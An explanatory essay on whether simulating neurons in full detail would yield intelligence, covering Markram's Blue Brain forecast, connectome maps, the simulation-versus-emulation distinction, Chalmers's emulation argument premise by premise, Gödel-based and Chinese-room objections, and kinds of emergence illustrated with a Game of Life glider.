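# Would simulating neurons in full detail produce intelligence?

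## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

In brain simulation, neuroscientists write equations for nerve cells, connect many of these model cells in a computer and observe what the network does. They usually aim to understand the brain and to test treatments for its disorders. Some people in the field also make a stronger claim, that a detailed enough simulation would be intelligent. They reason that intelligence is what neurons do together, so a good enough model of the neurons would do it too.

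The best-known statement of that view dates from July 2009. Henry Markram, the neuroscientist who ran the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, had spent four years on a computer model of a small piece of rodent cortex, the outer sheet of the mammalian brain. In *A brain in a supercomputer* (Markram, 2009), a talk at the TEDGlobal conference in Oxford, he said that a human brain could come next and that "we can do it within 10 years." He promised that if the work succeeded, a hologram would talk to the conference in 2019. The BBC's *Artificial brain '10 years away'* reported the forecast as a "functional artificial human brain" within a decade, but nobody has built one.

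Markram was clearer about the date than about what he was promising. *Seed Magazine* once asked him what such a model would be capable of, and he replied, "Everything. I mean everything." Ten years later, Yong (2019) reported in *The Human Brain Project Hasn’t Lived Up to Its Promise* that Markram said he had never intended the simulation to do much of anything, and described it as a test bed on which scientists could try out hypotheses without experimenting on animals. A test bed succeeds if its cells fire as real cells do, while a hologram that holds a conversation has to understand its audience. The Human Brain Project, the European programme that Markram founded, ran for a decade with around 500 scientists and some €600 million, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*. Markram blamed political resistance for the slow progress.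 The missed deadline counts against his schedule, but it doesn't settle whether a simulation with the promised detail would be intelligent.

### Neurons, spikes, synapses and connectomes

A neuron is a cell that collects signals on its branches and sends signals to other cells. When the combined effect of the incoming signals pushes its voltage past a threshold, it fires a spike, an electrical pulse of about a millisecond that runs down its output fibre to synapses, the junctions with other neurons. At most synapses, the spike releases chemicals that make the receiving cell more likely to fire (an excitatory synapse) or less likely (an inhibitory one). At some junctions, current passes directly from cell to cell. Synapses grow stronger or weaker with experience, a change called plasticity. Not every neuron spikes. Probably only a few neurons in the roundworm *C. elegans* do (Zanichelli, Schons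 and colleagues, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, 2025), and its motor neurons seem to work with voltages that vary gradually.

A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, and by how many synapses. In *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024) reserve the word for a map of an entire nervous system, or at least an entire brain, much as "genome" refers to all of an organism's DNA. To make one, researchers preserve a dead brain, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick, photograph each section with an electron microscope and trace every cell from one picture to the next. In *The Structure of the Nervous System of the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans*, White, Southgate and colleagues (1986) did most of this by hand, on about 8,000 prints, and pieced the worm's map together from several animals. For the fly brain mapped in the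 2024 paper, software did the first tracing, and people then spent an estimated 33 person-years correcting it.

Those two maps come with counts of actual cells, but the numbers for larger brains are estimates. The mouse figure below is the round number used in Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer*. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) traces the well-known human figure of 86 billion to a 2009 study of four male brains, and calculates that four brains can only place the average between 73 and 99 billion. A later study of five elderly women, using the same method, gave 61 to 73 billion.

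| Animal | Neurons | Wiring that researchers have mapped | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worm (*C. elegans* hermaphrodite) | 302 | Whole nervous system, about 5,000 chemical synapses | White and colleagues |
| Fruit fly (adult female, brain only) | 139,255 | Whole brain, 54.5 million synapses | Dorkenwald and colleagues |
| Mouse | about 70 million | One cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 120,000 neurons | Schons; Zanichelli and colleagues |
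| Human | about 86 billion (61 to 99 billion) | About one cubic millimetre of cortex, with 104 neurons fully checked | Goriely; Zanichelli and colleagues |

The number of neurons in the table increases roughly 460-fold from worm to fly, 500-fold from fly to mouse and 1,200-fold from mouse to human. Of these four species, only the worm and the fly have complete maps.

### Simulation and emulation

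Many writers use "simulation" and "emulation" interchangeably. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, took the word "emulation" from computing, where one machine emulates another by reproducing its low-level operations. They define a simulation as mimicking a system's outward results, and an emulation as mimicking the internal causes of those results, at some chosen level of description.

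They also give a formal version. Suppose a brain has a state *x* that changes from moment to moment by a rule *f*, given inputs *I*, and that a second rule *g* turns the state into outputs *O*:

*x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)),  *O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*))

A model has its own state *X*, a rule *F* for how that state changes, and a rule *G* for its output. It simulates the brain if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if, in addition, *F* is the same rule as *f*, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. The extra condition rules out a model that changes state by the wrong rule but has a *G* that someone has tuned to give the right outputs.

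No model could strictly meet the definition, because none could track a particular brain for long. As few as three connected neurons can behave chaotically, and in a chaotic system tiny initial differences grow until two runs have nothing in common. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, that the model's errors should be smaller than the noise already present in the brain. The model would then behave in a way the original brain might have.

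Zanichelli and colleagues adopt the same distinction and illustrate it with a language model trained on one person's diary. Such a model could reproduce the diarist's style and opinions convincingly. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make up a plausible one, whereas an emulation of the diarist's brain would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none. A diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the diarist's brain, so many different models could fit the text equally well but give different answers to questions it doesn't cover.

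The example concerns fidelity to one person, which is different from intelligence. A diary model that invents a childhood might still be good at solving problems, and a perfect emulation of a worm would be only as intelligent as the worm. Schons refuses to call large language models brain simulators because they process information with a different architecture, much as an airplane flies without feathers or flapping muscles. In these terms, reproducing neurons in full detail is emulation, although nearly everyone calls it simulation. Because the definition depends on a chosen level, one model can emulate a brain at the level of whole cells while only simulating the chemistry inside them.

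### Intelligence and consciousness

Intelligence here means the ability to reach goals across varied and unfamiliar situations, including by learning. This definition concerns behaviour and allows for degrees. Even the worm has a little intelligence, since it learns to approach odours it has met with food and to avoid those it has met with harm. It is fair to expect a simulated animal to cope about as well as the real one in situations its builders did not prepare it for.

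Sandberg and Bostrom list several levels of success for brain emulation. A "functional brain emulation" only has to produce basic activity of the same kind as a brain's, such as the slow waves of deep sleep. A "species generic" emulation has to produce the full range of behaviour and learning capacity typical of the species. Intelligence in the sense above belongs to the species-generic level. A network whose cells fire in lifelike rhythms may have reached only the functional level. Those rhythms are weak evidence of intelligence, because a brain in dreamless sleep has them too.

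They list consciousness, or subjective experience, separately and mark it as involving philosophical criteria. To them, an emulation that can fill a human social role, such as doing all the tasks of a job, does not appear to need any strong metaphysical assumption. A conscious emulation does need one, which is that different physical systems, such as a brain and a computer, can have the same mental state. Someone can therefore expect an emulated brain to do a job and still doubt that it feels anything. Researchers in the field often set consciousness aside for this reason. In *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation*, Muehlhauser (2014) asked the neuroscientist Randal Koene how much detail an emulation would need to meet the social-role standard, which he specified "so as to set aside questions of consciousness". Markram's 2009 talk did not separate consciousness from ability. He went from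 electrical patterns in a model of rodent cortex to the "reality" that the model creates, and described no test of whether the model could do anything.

### Three different claims

"A detailed enough simulation of neurons would be intelligent" can mean three things. The copy claim is that an exact copy of a particular brain would be intelligent. The generic claim is that a generic brain built from average data would be. The scale claim is that any structured computation would be if it were large enough. People easily switch between these claims, but evidence for one does not always support the others.

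The copy claim is that someone could scan one brain and build software so faithful to it that it would behave in essentially the same way. The copy would have the original's memories and skills, so its makers could produce intelligence without knowing how it works. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that simulating every particle in the brain would plausibly succeed, provided that mental facts depend wholly on physical ones. People still dispute whether a much coarser simulation would work, and whether any scan could capture the detail it would need.

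The generic claim doesn't require copying a particular brain. Builders take samples from many animals, measure the kinds of cell and how often one kind connects to another, and fill a volume with artificial cells that follow those statistics. Markram worked this way. When his team swapped neurons, moved them or changed their number, the individual connections changed but the overall pattern of the circuit did not, and he concluded that members of a species share one "fabric". This approach may leave out what an animal has learned. A rule that cells of one type contact cells of another type one time in ten determines how many connections to draw but not which ones, and learning may be stored in which ones exist. Markram acknowledged something similar when he said that his model was untrained and compared the cortex to a grand piano with a million keys that takes years to master.

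Maps of fly brains give some support to each side. Dorkenwald and colleagues report that their map of one fly's brain largely matches an earlier partial map of another's in the number of cells of each type and in the strong connections, which suggests that one wiring diagram can represent the species. But the principal cells of the mushroom body, the structure a fly needs to learn about odours, vary a great deal between individuals. A simulation built from a generic wiring diagram might therefore reproduce inborn behaviour fairly well but still have to learn everything else.

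Some models that look like copies of a specific brain are closer to generic. In 2024 a team at Fudan University in China ran a model with 86 billion simplified neurons and based its wiring on an MRI scan of one researcher's brain. MRI is far too coarse to show single cells, Schons notes, so the team had to make educated guesses about which neurons connect.

The scale claim treats the brain as only one example of a large computation, so the natural place to test it is in artificial neural networks, which engineers make bigger each year. Neuron counts alone give it little support. An elephant has an estimated 257 billion neurons, about three times the human number, so any truth in the claim must depend heavily on the computation being "structured". The scale claim is also the boldest of the three, because if it were true, copied and generic brains would presumably be intelligent too, as very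 large structured computations. But a perfect copy of a human brain could be intelligent even if most large computations were not, and the failure of a brain built from averages would not refute the copy claim.

These disagreements often rest on an older one about wholes and parts. A reductionist says that what a brain does follows from its neurons, their arrangement and the laws they obey, so a model that got all of these right would do what the brain does. An emergentist says that a brain has properties that are new relative to its neurons, though emergentists disagree about whether anyone could deduce those properties from the neurons, even in principle. A critic of emergence says that the word names what we don't understand about how neurons produce intelligence without explaining it, so "intelligence will emerge" is a hope rather than a prediction.

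Sandberg and Bostrom write that an emulation's behaviour is "emergent from the low-level properties" and that the experimenters may or may not understand it. This is reasonable for a copied brain, because those parts in that arrangement already produced intelligence in the original. The critic's complaint is strongest when a simulated brain is assembled from averages, because there is no original to show that its arrangement produces intelligence.

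## Setting out the argument for simulation, premise by premise

The philosopher David Chalmers put the case for intelligent simulation into a form short enough to check line by line. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, called it the emulation argument. Lightly reworded, it runs:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, people will have the capacity to emulate this machine.
3. If they emulate it, there will be artificial intelligence (AI).
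4. So, unless something prevents it, there will be AI before long.

He uses "machine" to mean any complex system whose parts obey laws and interact lawfully, and he thinks every organ in the body is one. "AI" means a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "before long" means within centuries. A disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban could prevent AI by stopping people from using a capacity they had.

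The argument is most likely to fail at its second premise. Chalmers defines emulation as simulating the brain's internal processes "in enough detail to replicate approximate patterns of behavior". A model that did not behave roughly as the brain does would therefore not count as an emulation, so all that remains to be shown for the third premise is that a system that behaves as humans do is intelligent. Chalmers gives two reasons for the second premise. He argues that simulating microphysical processes closely enough would emulate any machine, and that there is no limit to how closely one can simulate them. This reason concerns what is possible in principle, whatever resources it would take. He also forecasts no limit to scientists' progress in modelling biological machines.

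Sandberg and Bostrom had already broken that second line into smaller assumptions. They followed a rule from Nick Szabo, who holds that designers of an untested technology should list the claims that no laboratory has checked, together with experiments that would check them. Their list, joined to Chalmers's first and third lines, gives an argument with eight premises:

1. Physicalism: what a brain does depends entirely on its physical parts, their arrangement and the laws they obey.
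2. Computability: a computer can work out what those parts will do. If some of it lies beyond any computer, that remainder makes no difference to behaviour.
3. Scale separation: somewhere between single atoms and the whole brain there is a level of detail below which a model can ignore the rest.
4. Component tractability: scientists can understand the parts at that level well enough to model them accurately.
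5. Non-organicism: builders who know the parts and how they interact do not also need to understand the whole brain.
6. Simulation tractability: someone can build a computer able to run the model.
7. Brain-centredness: the model has to include the brain and some parts of the body, but not the entire body.
8. Performance: a system that does what an intelligent being does, across the same range of situations, is intelligent.

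If all eight are true, people can build a simulated brain that is intelligent.

### What follows, and what does not

Sandberg and Bostrom's definition of emulation makes it possible to check the central step. As before, *x*, *f* and *g* are the brain's state and rules, and *X*, *F* and *G* are the model's. Let *h* be the relabelling that pairs each state of the brain with one state of the model. The model is a perfect copy if it starts in the matching state, *X*(0) = *h*(*x*(0)), and if for every state and every input *I*

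*F*(*I*, *h*(*x*)) = *h*(*f*(*I*, *x*)),  *G*(*h*(*x*)) = *g*(*x*)

After one step, the model is in the state *F*(*I*, *h*(*x*(0))). By the first equation this equals *h*(*f*(*I*, *x*(0))), which is *h*(*x*(1)). This is the state that matches the brain's new state, so by the second equation the model gives the same output as the brain. The same reasoning applies to every later step.

The equations hold for every input, so the model also matches the brain in situations that are new to both. The state *x* includes the strengths of the synapses, so *f* includes the rules by which experience changes them, and the model learns whatever the brain would have learned. Because of noise, a realistic copy would not do exactly what the original did, but it would solve problems about as well. If the original can reach its goals in varied and unfamiliar situations, then so can the copy. The proof does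 not require knowing what intelligence consists of.

The argument depends on the copy having all the relevant causes. If the model leaves one out, the first equation fails for some states and inputs, and the proof doesn't show which causes are relevant. Scale separation, if true, guarantees that some level of detail is enough, but not which one. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven candidate levels, from large functional modules down to quantum interactions between molecules.

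Sandberg and Bostrom base the possibility of emulation on the physical Church-Turing thesis, the claim that a Turing machine, an idealised computer, can compute anything that a physical process can. They add that even if the thesis is true, the computation might not be feasible in practice.

The proof also assumes that there is an original to copy, so it supports the copy claim and does nothing for the generic one.

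### Whether the brain is physical and computable

Cartesian dualists deny physicalism. They believe the mind is nonphysical and acts on the brain. If they are right, a model of the brain's physical parts would leave out one of the causes of behaviour. Chalmers thinks there is little evidence for this view but does not consider the matter entirely settled. To refute physicalism in the sense the argument needs, someone would have to find neurons firing in ways their physical surroundings could not explain. A dualist who believes that consciousness is nonphysical but that physical causes fully explain behaviour can accept the whole argument. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness.

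Computability has better-known opponents. In 1961 the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that the human mind is not a Turing machine, and the physicist Roger Penrose revived his argument in books published in 1989 and 1994. A review of the later book in the Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society, *Shadows of the mind, by Roger Penrose* (1995), opens with Penrose's claim to have an argument for "a non-computational ingredient in our conscious thinking".

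Both men start from a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931 about formal systems, which are fixed sets of axioms with rules for deriving further statements. For any consistent system that can prove a moderate amount of arithmetic, one can write a sentence that means, in effect, "this system cannot prove this sentence". If the system proved the sentence, the sentence would be false and the system would contradict itself. So a consistent system cannot prove the sentence, which means the sentence is true.

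According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, Lucas next matched machines with formal systems. A machine has a limited number of built-in assumptions and types of operation, so one could write them down as axioms and rules, and whatever arithmetic the machine can produce will be the theorems of that system. The machine can never produce its own Gödel sentence, but a human can see that the sentence is true, so the human is not that machine. Adding the sentence to the machine's axioms only creates a different machine with a different Gödel sentence.

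Many critics object that a system's Gödel sentence is true only if the system is consistent. Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so if people are such systems, they cannot prove that they are consistent. Lucas replied that people contradict themselves by mistake and give up a contradiction when they notice it, whereas an inconsistent machine would affirm both halves. In 1967 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf raised a different difficulty, which seems more damaging for brain simulations. To write a system's Gödel sentence, one has to understand how the system works, and whatever system the human mind embodies may be too complicated for anyone to understand. A model of 86 billion neurons would surely be that complicated. If nobody can write its Gödel sentence, nobody can point to the truth that people see and the simulation cannot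 prove. Lucas answered that other mathematicians, and computers, could help him in principle. The logician Wes Wrigley also argues, in *Gödel and the nature of the mind*, that the incompleteness theorems do not show that the mind is non-computational.

Chalmers has another reply, but it doesn't defend the claim that a computer simulation would be intelligent. Penrose allows that the brain is a mechanical system, one that relies on quantum processes no algorithm can reproduce. Engineers might then build a device that uses the same processes, and that device would be an artificial intelligence. Chalmers's conclusion would still hold, because it concerns artificial systems of any kind. But if Penrose is right, a simulation on an ordinary computer would lack something the brain uses, however many neurons it included. Chalmers defends his argument in the same way against the philosopher Hubert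 Dreyfus, who denied that the brain works by following rules about symbols. In that case the reply also defends the claim about simulation, because a simulation of neurons need not contain any such rules.

The direct way to refute computability would be to find a process in neurons that no algorithm can approximate and show that behaviour depends on it. The Gödel arguments offer only an inference that such a process exists, based on what mathematicians can supposedly see to be true.

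The philosopher Corry Shores accepts most of the roadmap's framework, but in *Misbehaving Machines* (2011) he suggests that the brain may depend on analogue computation, which works with continuously varying quantities, or on randomness too wild for a complete emulation. He predicts that the copy of a particular person would drift away from the original over time. It probably would, but two equally clever people also differ, so the drift matters much less to whether the copy is intelligent than to whether someone could survive as a copy.

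### The level of detail and the parts

Physicists already rely on scale separation when they predict how the light in a laser builds up and dies away without following single atoms. Similarly, a programmer can emulate one computer on another without modelling the currents in its circuits. A turbulent fluid can't be simplified this way, because what happens at the smallest scales keeps changing what happens at the largest. If the brain resembled the fluid, Sandberg and Bostrom write, whole brain emulation would be infeasible. A critic in The New Atlantis wants defenders of emulation to first answer questions including which physical properties a simulation may omit. This asks too much in one respect, because a builder who is unsure can include more detail than necessary. Sandberg and Bostrom expect that early emulations might need a finer level of detail than later ones, since nobody will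 yet know what is safe to omit.

Extra detail takes more computing power, however, which ties scale separation to both tractability premises. Towards the bottom of Sandberg and Bostrom's list, the physics is simple and well understood, but the computing load grows enormously and may become impossible to meet at the quantum level. Towards the top, the simulation needs little computing power, but someone has to know what whole brain regions compute, which is far harder to discover than how a molecule moves. All three premises have to be true of the same level. Easily understood atoms and easily simulated brain regions would not help if the level that mattered lay in between and was hard both to understand and to simulate.

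Component tractability would fail if scientists kept finding parts whose behaviour they could not predict from anything they could measure. Arkady Plotnitsky, who wrote one of the 26 commentaries in a symposium on Chalmers's article, suspected that the brain might be too complex to emulate any time soon. In a reply also titled *The Singularity*, Chalmers gave a rough timetable. He thought it more than likely that by 2100 people would be able to simulate single cells, their connections and their plasticity very well. He allowed another century for whatever else proves relevant inside neurons and in the brain's overall layout, and a third century for the body and its surroundings. He called these "seat-of-the-pants estimates" and said they were not science. His version of the argument allows centuries for the work, so predicting results within a decade is a different and much riskier claim.

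Shores uses the example of a swarm of gnats to explain non-organicism. A single gnat's flight looks erratic, while the swarm moves smoothly, as if it had a mind of its own. A modeller who knows how one gnat responds to its neighbours can simulate thousands of them together and see the swarm's motion appear, without having studied swarms.

Shores then cites the neurologist Todd Feinberg against the premise. In Feinberg's account of recognising one's grandmother, some neurons pass on the whole visual scene, others pick out lines, others shapes, and one cell at the end fires only for her. No layer ranks above the others, and recognition takes all of them working together. Shores infers that modellers could not emulate the lower levels and wait for the rest to appear, because they would already need to understand the higher levels. This doesn't seem to follow, because if every layer consists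 of neurons, a model that includes all the neurons includes all the layers, working together as they did in the brain. Someone who believes in strong emergence has a better reason to reject non-organicism, since strong emergence implies that no amount of knowledge about the parts would reveal what the whole does.

The premise is hard to refute by experiment. If a model with seemingly correct parts did nothing intelligent, its builders could always suspect a missing part or a wrong parameter value before the principle. They would also need to know something about what the whole brain does to notice the failure. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that emulation is impossible without some understanding of what the brain does, to recognise which data matter and to test the result.

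### Bodies and surroundings

Brain-centredness conflicts with two schools in the philosophy of mind. Defenders of the embodied mind hold that the body is part of thinking, so that moving around, for example, is a form of cognition and not only a help to it. Defenders of the extended mind go further and count outside objects, such as a phone, as parts of a person's mind. If either school is right, a simulated brain with no body and no world would be missing part of the mind.

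Chalmers answers that builders can supply whatever is missing. They can put the simulated brain in a robot among other intelligent beings, or use more computing to simulate its physical and cultural surroundings too. He helped to found the extended-mind view, in a 1998 paper with Andy Clark, and evidently sees no conflict between that view and simulation. The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum, a sceptic about emulation, agrees. He argues in *Everything and More* (2022) that these theories restrict the surroundings a simulated brain needs, not the hardware it can run on. Anyone able to copy a whole brain should find it far easier to add senses, movement and some objects to handle. To overturn brain-centredness, someone would have to show that behaviour depends on the body in so much detail that simulating the body is as hard as simulating the brain.

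### Performance and understanding

If intelligence is the ability to reach goals in varied situations, the performance premise is true by definition. Chalmers also secures it by definition, stipulating that intelligence in his argument means behaviour and dispositions to behave. Many philosophers would defend the stronger claim that a perfect copy would understand things as well as act intelligently. Functionalists hold that a state is a belief, for example, because of the job it does: perception causes it, reasoning uses it as a premise, and it combines with desires to produce action. Anything that does this job is a belief, whether it occurs in a brain or in silicon, a possibility philosophers call multiple realizability. Hilary Putnam, one of functionalism's founders, wrote that an electronic computer could match a machine of cogs and wheels, or a group of clerks with pencil and paper,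 if some correspondence between their states preserved the relations among those states. The relabelling *h* is such a correspondence, so a functionalist can accept the stronger claim.

The philosopher John Searle accepted that a program could produce the right behaviour but denied that it would understand anything. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagined himself locked in a room, using an English rulebook to answer questions in Chinese. He would match symbols by their shapes and pass out answers that looked like a native speaker's, without understanding a word of Chinese. He concluded that running a program is never enough, by itself, for understanding.

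Some of Searle's critics asked what would happen if the program simulated every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle replied with a version of his Chinese room in which a man opens and closes valves on water pipes as the rulebook directs. Each connection stands for a synapse, and correct Chinese comes out at the far end. He argued that neither the man nor the pipes understands Chinese, so a program that reproduces the pattern of firing leaves out what matters, the causal power of real neurons to produce understanding. He added that we don't expect a simulated rainstorm to get us wet, so we shouldn't expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything.

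The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* collects several replies from Searle's opponents. Paul and Patricia Churchland point out that their brains understand English although none of their neurons does, so the ignorance of the man at the valves doesn't prove that the whole system lacks understanding. In the version with pipes, Searle also can no longer appeal to his own failure to understand, which leaves him only the intuition that plumbing doesn't think.

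Another answer uses the story of Otto, a patient whose neurons fail one at a time. Surgeons replace each with an artificial neuron that Searle operates by radio, following a program, so that it behaves exactly as the original did. Otto's behaviour never changes, so if he loses his understanding, he still says everything he would have said otherwise, including that he understands. It is hard to say at which neuron he would lose it, or why.

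The comparison with the rainstorm is weak when applied to performance. Rain makes a town wet because it is water, and no computation supplies water. A brain mostly supplies the body with signals, and a computer can send signals to a real arm or loudspeaker. Searle similarly grants that his desk adding machine can calculate although it has no intentionality, the property of being about something. His thought experiments all assume that the program's answers are as good as a person's, so they give no reason to expect that a simulated brain would be bad at solving problems. They are arguments about understanding, and they challenge the performance premise only if intelligence must include understanding.

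Searle also accepts that people might make an artificial thinker. He writes of a manufactured nervous system sufficiently like ours, "If you can exactly duplicate the causes, you could duplicate the effects." He differs from Chalmers over whether a program can duplicate the relevant causes or only describe them.

### Mandelbaum on what a connectome fixes

Mandelbaum assumes, for the sake of argument, that physicalism is true and that a computer could in principle compute every neural event. He asks whether copying a person's connectome would reproduce their psychology, including their intelligence and personality, or whether finer details matter.

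He argues that finer details matter. A wiring diagram leaves out serotonin, dopamine and the other chemicals that alter how neurons behave, sometimes silencing a whole circuit or changing its rhythm. It also omits hormones such as testosterone, which helps predict aggression. Drugs can quickly bring on sleep, excitement or hallucinations, probably without changing any connections. He finds it implausible that this chemistry could change the basic function of every neuron without affecting the mind.

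This leaves functionalists with an awkward choice. They can become what Mandelbaum calls subneural functionalists and hold that the states that matter lie below the level of the neuron, perhaps far below. A model would then need much more data, and if it needed data on every molecule, he thinks the project would be infeasible even in the medium to long term. Or they can accept the biological theory of consciousness, associated with Ned Block, on which only the right biological machinery can be conscious. Mandelbaum doesn't claim that this theory is true, only that it remains a serious possibility.

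He thinks consciousness affects ability through motivation. Wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, so a simulated brain that felt nothing might want nothing, and so do nothing on its own. It might not even have beliefs, since many philosophers think only creatures with desires have beliefs. Such uploads would be "giant calculators" that nobody understood or knew how to control.

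His conclusion is more cautious than these passages suggest. He agrees that there is no knock-down argument against whole brain emulation, but sees reason for serious scepticism about whether it is viable. He does not rule out uploading, and writes that people may one day load full wiring diagrams into hardware just like ours. But he says this would be cloning a brain rather than emulating it, and should seem much further off than today's futurists predict.

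The evidence from chemistry is the strongest part of Mandelbaum's case, and it counts heavily against the view that the wiring is enough. But Sandberg and Bostrom concentrate on levels of detail from networks of spiking neurons to models that include ion channels and neurotransmitter concentrations, so they don't rely on wiring alone. Mandelbaum also says that simulating detail below the level of the neuron would contradict non-organicism. That seems wrong, because knowing more about the parts is still knowledge of the parts. The extra detail instead makes the two tractability premises harder to satisfy, because the components become harder to measure and the simulation harder to run.

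The argument from motivation works against a bare connectome, which could well lack the chemistry that produces desire, but it is weaker against a more detailed model. If feeling hungry helps cause an animal to look for food, an emulation must reproduce that effect, because an emulation reproduces every cause of the animal's behaviour. If the feeling has no such effect, the model will look for food without it. To maintain the objection at every level of detail, Mandelbaum would have to say that feelings change behaviour in ways that no computer can calculate, but he has already granted, for the sake of argument, that a computer can calculate every neural event.

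## Asking what the word "emergence" explains

The premise of non-organicism allows builders to model a brain's parts without understanding the whole. It does not explain how the parts together produce intelligence, and people who accept the premise often answer that intelligence emerges. How much that answer explains depends on what they mean by "emerges". Some philosophers use "emergence" for properties that nobody could deduce from the parts, while others include properties that anyone could deduce with enough patience. In its loosest sense, the word covers any property that a whole has and its parts lack.

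### Clocks, salt and ammonia

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*, George Henry Lewes first used the word "emergence" for a philosophical position in 1875. The Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad later gave that position its most developed early form. In *Mechanism and Its Alternatives* (Broad, 1925), he asked why some things, such as living and dead bodies, behave so differently from each other, and compared three kinds of theory.

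A theory of a special component attributes the difference to an ingredient. Chemists, for example, explain the different behaviour of common salt and silver chloride partly by the fact that one contains sodium and the other silver. Some biologists of Broad's time explained life in the same way, by an "entelechy" that directs living bodies and occurs in nothing else. Broad found this unsatisfactory, partly because nobody had ever isolated an entelechy or moved one from a living man into a corpse.

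A mechanistic theory needs no such ingredient. It holds that one could deduce what the whole does from how its parts behave on their own or in simpler wholes. For example, someone who has never seen a clock can predict what it will do if they know how it is put together and the general laws of springs and rigid bodies.

A theory of emergence also does without the special ingredient. But according to such a theory, even someone who knew everything about how the parts behave alone and in other combinations, and how they are arranged in this whole, could not deduce what the whole will do.

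Broad took this seriously because predicting a whole always requires two pieces of knowledge: how the parts behave separately, and a law for combining their behaviour. For example, two taps that each fill a tank at a known rate may not fill it at the sum of those rates when both are open, since they may share a pipe and slow each other down. People forget that they use a combining law to predict how a clock behaves, because they have already tested it on many other machines. Broad knew of no such general law in chemistry. As far as he could tell, the only way to learn the properties of salt was to study salt. He still thought that the elements and their arrangement completely determined those properties, so the same elements in the same arrangement would always give the same substance.

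Chemistry was his most plausible example, but shortly after he wrote, quantum chemistry and molecular biochemistry began to connect the levels he had thought separate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy dates the decline of his view to this period. He could not deduce the properties of salt from those of sodium and chlorine because the physics available to him was too limited, which is a reason for caution about inferring from present ignorance that a deduction is impossible.

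Broad claimed to have settled the question for colours, temperatures and smells, but for behaviour he expected only to state the alternatives clearly. He imagined an archangel with unlimited mathematical ability who could also perceive microscopic structure. According to Closer To Truth's *Broad's Emergent Mind and Psychic Psi Factors*, the archangel could deduce that ammonia must have the structure it has, but not what it would smell like.

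### Strong, weak and nominal

Modern terms distinguish the phenomena that fit Broad's definition from those that don't. Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, calls a phenomenon strongly emergent if nobody could deduce the truths about it from truths about the lower level, even in principle. He calls it weakly emergent if it is merely unexpected, given the principles of the lower level. A strongly emergent phenomenon would require new fundamental laws of nature, whereas a weakly emergent one requires only the laws that govern the parts.

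Both definitions require more than a whole having properties that its parts lack. Chalmers points out that filing cabinets and decks of cards would have plenty of emergence in that loose sense, which the philosopher Mark Bedau calls nominal emergence. Bedau's *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* gives the example of a circle. A single point has no shape, so only the whole can be a circle. But anyone who knows that all the points lie at the same distance from a centre can see at once that they form a circle, and nothing about this is puzzling.

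### A glider, cell by cell

Weak emergence is easy to see in the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life. The game takes place on an unlimited grid of square cells, each alive or dead. Every cell has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. All cells change together in steps, following only two rules. A living cell stays alive if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and otherwise it dies. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are alive.

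A glider is a pattern of five living cells. The diagram shows one over four steps, with X for a living cell and a dot for a dead one.

```
start      step 1     step 2     step 3     step 4

. X . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . X .    X . X .    . . X .    . X . .    . . X .
X X X .    . X X .    X . X .    . . X X    . . . X
. . . .    . X . .    . X X .    . X X .    . X X X
```

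The table gives the reason for each change. It identifies cells by row and column, counted from the top left, so (1,2) is the cell in the top row that starts out alive.

| Step | Cells that die (living neighbours) | Cells that stay alive (living neighbours) | Dead cells with exactly three living neighbours, which come alive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (1,2) has 1; (3,1) has 1 | (2,3) has 3; (3,2) has 3; (3,3) has 2 | (2,1); (4,2) |
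| 2 | (2,1) has 1; (3,2) has 4 | (2,3) has 2; (3,3) has 3; (4,2) has 2 | (3,1); (4,3) |
| 3 | (2,3) has 1; (3,1) has 1 | (3,3) has 3; (4,2) has 3; (4,3) has 2 | (2,2); (3,4) |
| 4 | (2,2) has 1; (3,3) has 4 | (3,4) has 2; (4,2) has 2; (4,3) has 3 | (2,3); (4,4) |

At each step two cells die, two come alive and three stay alive. After four steps the five living cells form the original shape again, one row lower and one column further right. Since the rules are the same everywhere, the next four steps repeat the process from the new position, and the glider travels diagonally until it meets something.

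The rules cover only a cell and its neighbours, not shapes or travel, and no cell ever moves. Yet the rules and the starting cells determine everything that happens. Someone who had never seen a glider could find one by applying the rules with pencil and paper, just as Broad's observer could predict the clock's behaviour. For this reason Chalmers counts gliders as weakly but not strongly emergent.

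Bedau sets a stricter condition. He calls a property of the whole weakly emergent if it can be derived from complete facts about the parts, but only by simulation, that is, by working out what every part does at every step. A lone glider probably fails this test, because after the first four steps a formula gives its position, with 4*n* steps moving it *n* rows and *n* columns. A different five-cell pattern, the R pentomino, passes. It grows wildly and throws off gliders, and Bedau knows of no way to tell whether it will grow forever except to run it. It settles down after 1,103 steps, leaving stable debris in a region of 51 by 109 cells. A calculator of unlimited speed might give the answer instantly, but it would still have to go through the steps. Bedau's condition concerns which derivations exist, not which ones people have found, so if someone later found a shortcut, that would show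 that the property had never been weakly emergent.

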